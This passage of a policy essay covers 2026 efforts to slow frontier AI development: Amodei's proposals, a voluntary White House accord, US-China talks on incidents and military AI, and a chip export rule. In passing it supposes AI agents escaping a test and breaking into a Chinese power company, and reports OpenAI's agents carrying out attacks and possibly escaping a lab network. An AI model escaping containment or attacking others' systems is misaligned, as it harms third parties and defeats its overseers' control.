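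In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made the risks worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on speed usually benefits the leading company because it makes overtaking harder. Altman and Musk had less to gain from preserving the existing ranking, so their support is somewhat better evidence of real concern than Amodei's, although they gave up very little by agreeing in public.

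The plan's greatest difficulty is China. Amodei believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, but he did not want China to overtake the democracies in the meantime. If American companies slowed down by a year and Chinese ones did not, the American lead of a few months would disappear. For the plan to work, China would have to slow down too, or the American lead would have to become much longer first.

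Amodei wanted to lengthen America's lead over China by restricting China's access to chips and preventing the theft and unauthorised copying of American models. But these measures give China a reason to distrust the plan. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global governance. Alberto expected Amodei to fail because President Trump had also rejected a slowdown.

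In November, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend on how carefully people build the technology. He proposed principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) examined on 2 December in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. These principles include risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators and a "speed limit" to stop AI research from becoming fully self-sustaining. Such a law would avoid the problem Anthropic cited in February because it would also bind Anthropic's American competitors, but it would not bind China.

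### An accord without a speed limit

The American government chose a much weaker measure. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for them, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

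Auditors could find out whether a company follows its own rules, and companies might behave better if they expect an audit. But the accord does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI, so all six companies could sign without slowing down or having to trust one another.

A few days later, Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general, so the name is not evidence of a programme to build superintelligence.

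Trump's remarks made a mandatory limit seem unlikely. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he said in November that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology and called it "almost completely good", though he also said that "we have to be careful". Others wanted much more. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who had helped propose deterrence by sabotage and was now Meta's chief AI officer, warned against handing society over to AI and said that researchers would have to leave their "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

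### A channel for incidents

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September and agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs but said analysts welcomed the summit's new working groups, which might keep disputes from escalating.

The channel addresses a danger that exists even if neither country wants to attack. If American AI agents escaped from a test and entered the computers of a Chinese power company, Beijing would see what looked like an attack from the United States and might have only hours to decide whether it was deliberate. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who said it was unclear how either government could reassure the other in such a case.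 A message sent quickly might help, but the government receiving it would still have to decide whether to believe it, because a real attacker would also have reason to call its attack an accident.

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would tell the other. Much depends on these details. The governments might disagree, for instance, about whether a stolen model counts as such an incident or who should answer a message.

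Neither country had to slow down to set up the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, thought Trump was willing to talk because he was confident that America was ahead. Chan considered an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The two presidents met again on 19 November at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen. They spent about an hour together. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes them as unusually friendly in public.

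The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower description from the same interview, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

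The Chinese account is different. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* gives a longer summary of the Chinese statement with nearly the same sentence. Neither version of Xi's remark mentions the armed forces. Xi was also saying what the countries should do, whereas Bessent described an agreement between the two presidents.

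| | Bessent's account | The Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Military decisions, or major operations | AI in general |
| What it requires | That a human is involved | That AI stays under human control |
| Its form | An agreement between the presidents | A statement by Xi about what both countries should do |

These accounts are compatible, since a country that keeps all AI under human control will also control its military AI. But the two governments may not have accepted the same obligation. According to VOA, no written statement after the talks included the military agreement. By contrast, the White House published Xi and President Biden's November 2024 affirmation that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

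Even Bessent's version leaves open which military decisions would require a human. If a human must be involved in every military decision that AI makes, the agreement would forbid automatic defences against incoming missiles. If it covers only the launch of major operations, one officer could approve an invasion and leave all later targeting decisions to machines. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

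Monitoring the agreement would be hard. An inspector cannot easily tell from examining a drone whether a person will approve its targets, because a software update could remove that step. Both armed forces would be tempted to remove it in a war because waiting for a person's approval takes time. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. He feared that commanders under pressure would come to rely on the machine's recommendations. They could do so without breaking the agreement, because a human would still be involved.

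Keeping the promise could slow an army somewhat in battle, which might put it at a disadvantage, but the promise does not limit the development of more capable models. Bessent said that competition between the two countries would continue and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

### The chip rule of November 2026

Three days before the meeting, on the day Trump left for Asia, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Export controls had kept the most powerful American AI chips out of China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gave the rule's expected effective date as 19 November, the day of the presidents' meeting, but ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block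 China From Indirect Access* (2026) reported that it took effect immediately.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide a large amount of computing power to a company with headquarters in China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit equals about 760 of these chips, far fewer than developers use to train a leading model. Suppliers also need a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the US government thinks chips may reach China through these countries.

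The rule is not a complete ban, because officials will consider each application separately, and existing arrangements have 90 days to comply, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Chinese companies can still buy Nvidia's less advanced H200 with a licence, although Bessent said they had ordered few. He thought China was trying to build its own supply and was probably many years behind.

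The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent had also pressed for the incident channel. He evidently thought the United States could slow China down while reducing the risk of a crisis with it. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, but the administration did not postpone the new rule for the summit.

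The rule could affect a future slowdown in two ways. If it lengthens the American lead, American companies would have more time to be careful, as Amodei hoped. The rule also gives China another reason to think that Americans want to talk about safety only while they are ahead. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a distant follower is the competitor least willing to pause.

The rule also requires suppliers to obtain records of who a data centre's large customers are and who owns them. If the centre refuses to provide enough information, suppliers must assume the worst. Governments would need similar records to check an arms control agreement on the size of training runs. For now, the United States is collecting them to restrict China, and that is unlikely to make China more willing to open its own data centres to inspection.

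### Restraint, or agreement on what costs no speed

OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence from 2026 that competitors can restrain themselves when danger is visible. The company paused training twice, stopped using its own best models for 11 days and held back a product, without waiting for a rival to do the same.

But a company that cared only about itself might have done this too. Agents that break into other firms' computers can expose their developer to lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, and an agent that can get out of a laboratory's network may have found a way for thieves to get in. Even a fierce competitor has reason to prevent accidents that would mostly harm itself. The models of racing predict that developers will take too little care to avoid harm that falls mostly on other people, and the pauses are weaker evidence about that. They were also short, and they ended when OpenAI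 was satisfied with its own repairs.

The joint measures fit a more pessimistic reading, that rivals agree only to measures that don't slow them down. The White House Accord, the incident channel and the understanding on military AI all left the companies and both countries free to build more capable models as fast as they could. Amodei's proposals for common limits would have slowed development, but they were not adopted.

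Undemanding measures can still make more demanding ones possible later. In RAND's repeated game, two countries can hold back for a long time if each quickly notices when the other cheats. Outside evaluators could detect cheating among American companies, which would then have less reason to fear that a rival was secretly racing ahead. But neither the September agreement nor the one in Shenzhen puts anyone inside the other country's laboratories, so evaluators would help least in the rivalry that Amodei found hardest to solve.

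Visible danger can also lead to more racing. After its own AI agents carried out attacks, OpenAI stopped to repair its systems, whereas Bessent cited cyberattacks that used Chinese models as a reason for American laboratories to stay ahead. A government is likely to slow down after an accident only if it blames the technology rather than the rival that built the system, since blaming the rival gives it a reason to go faster.
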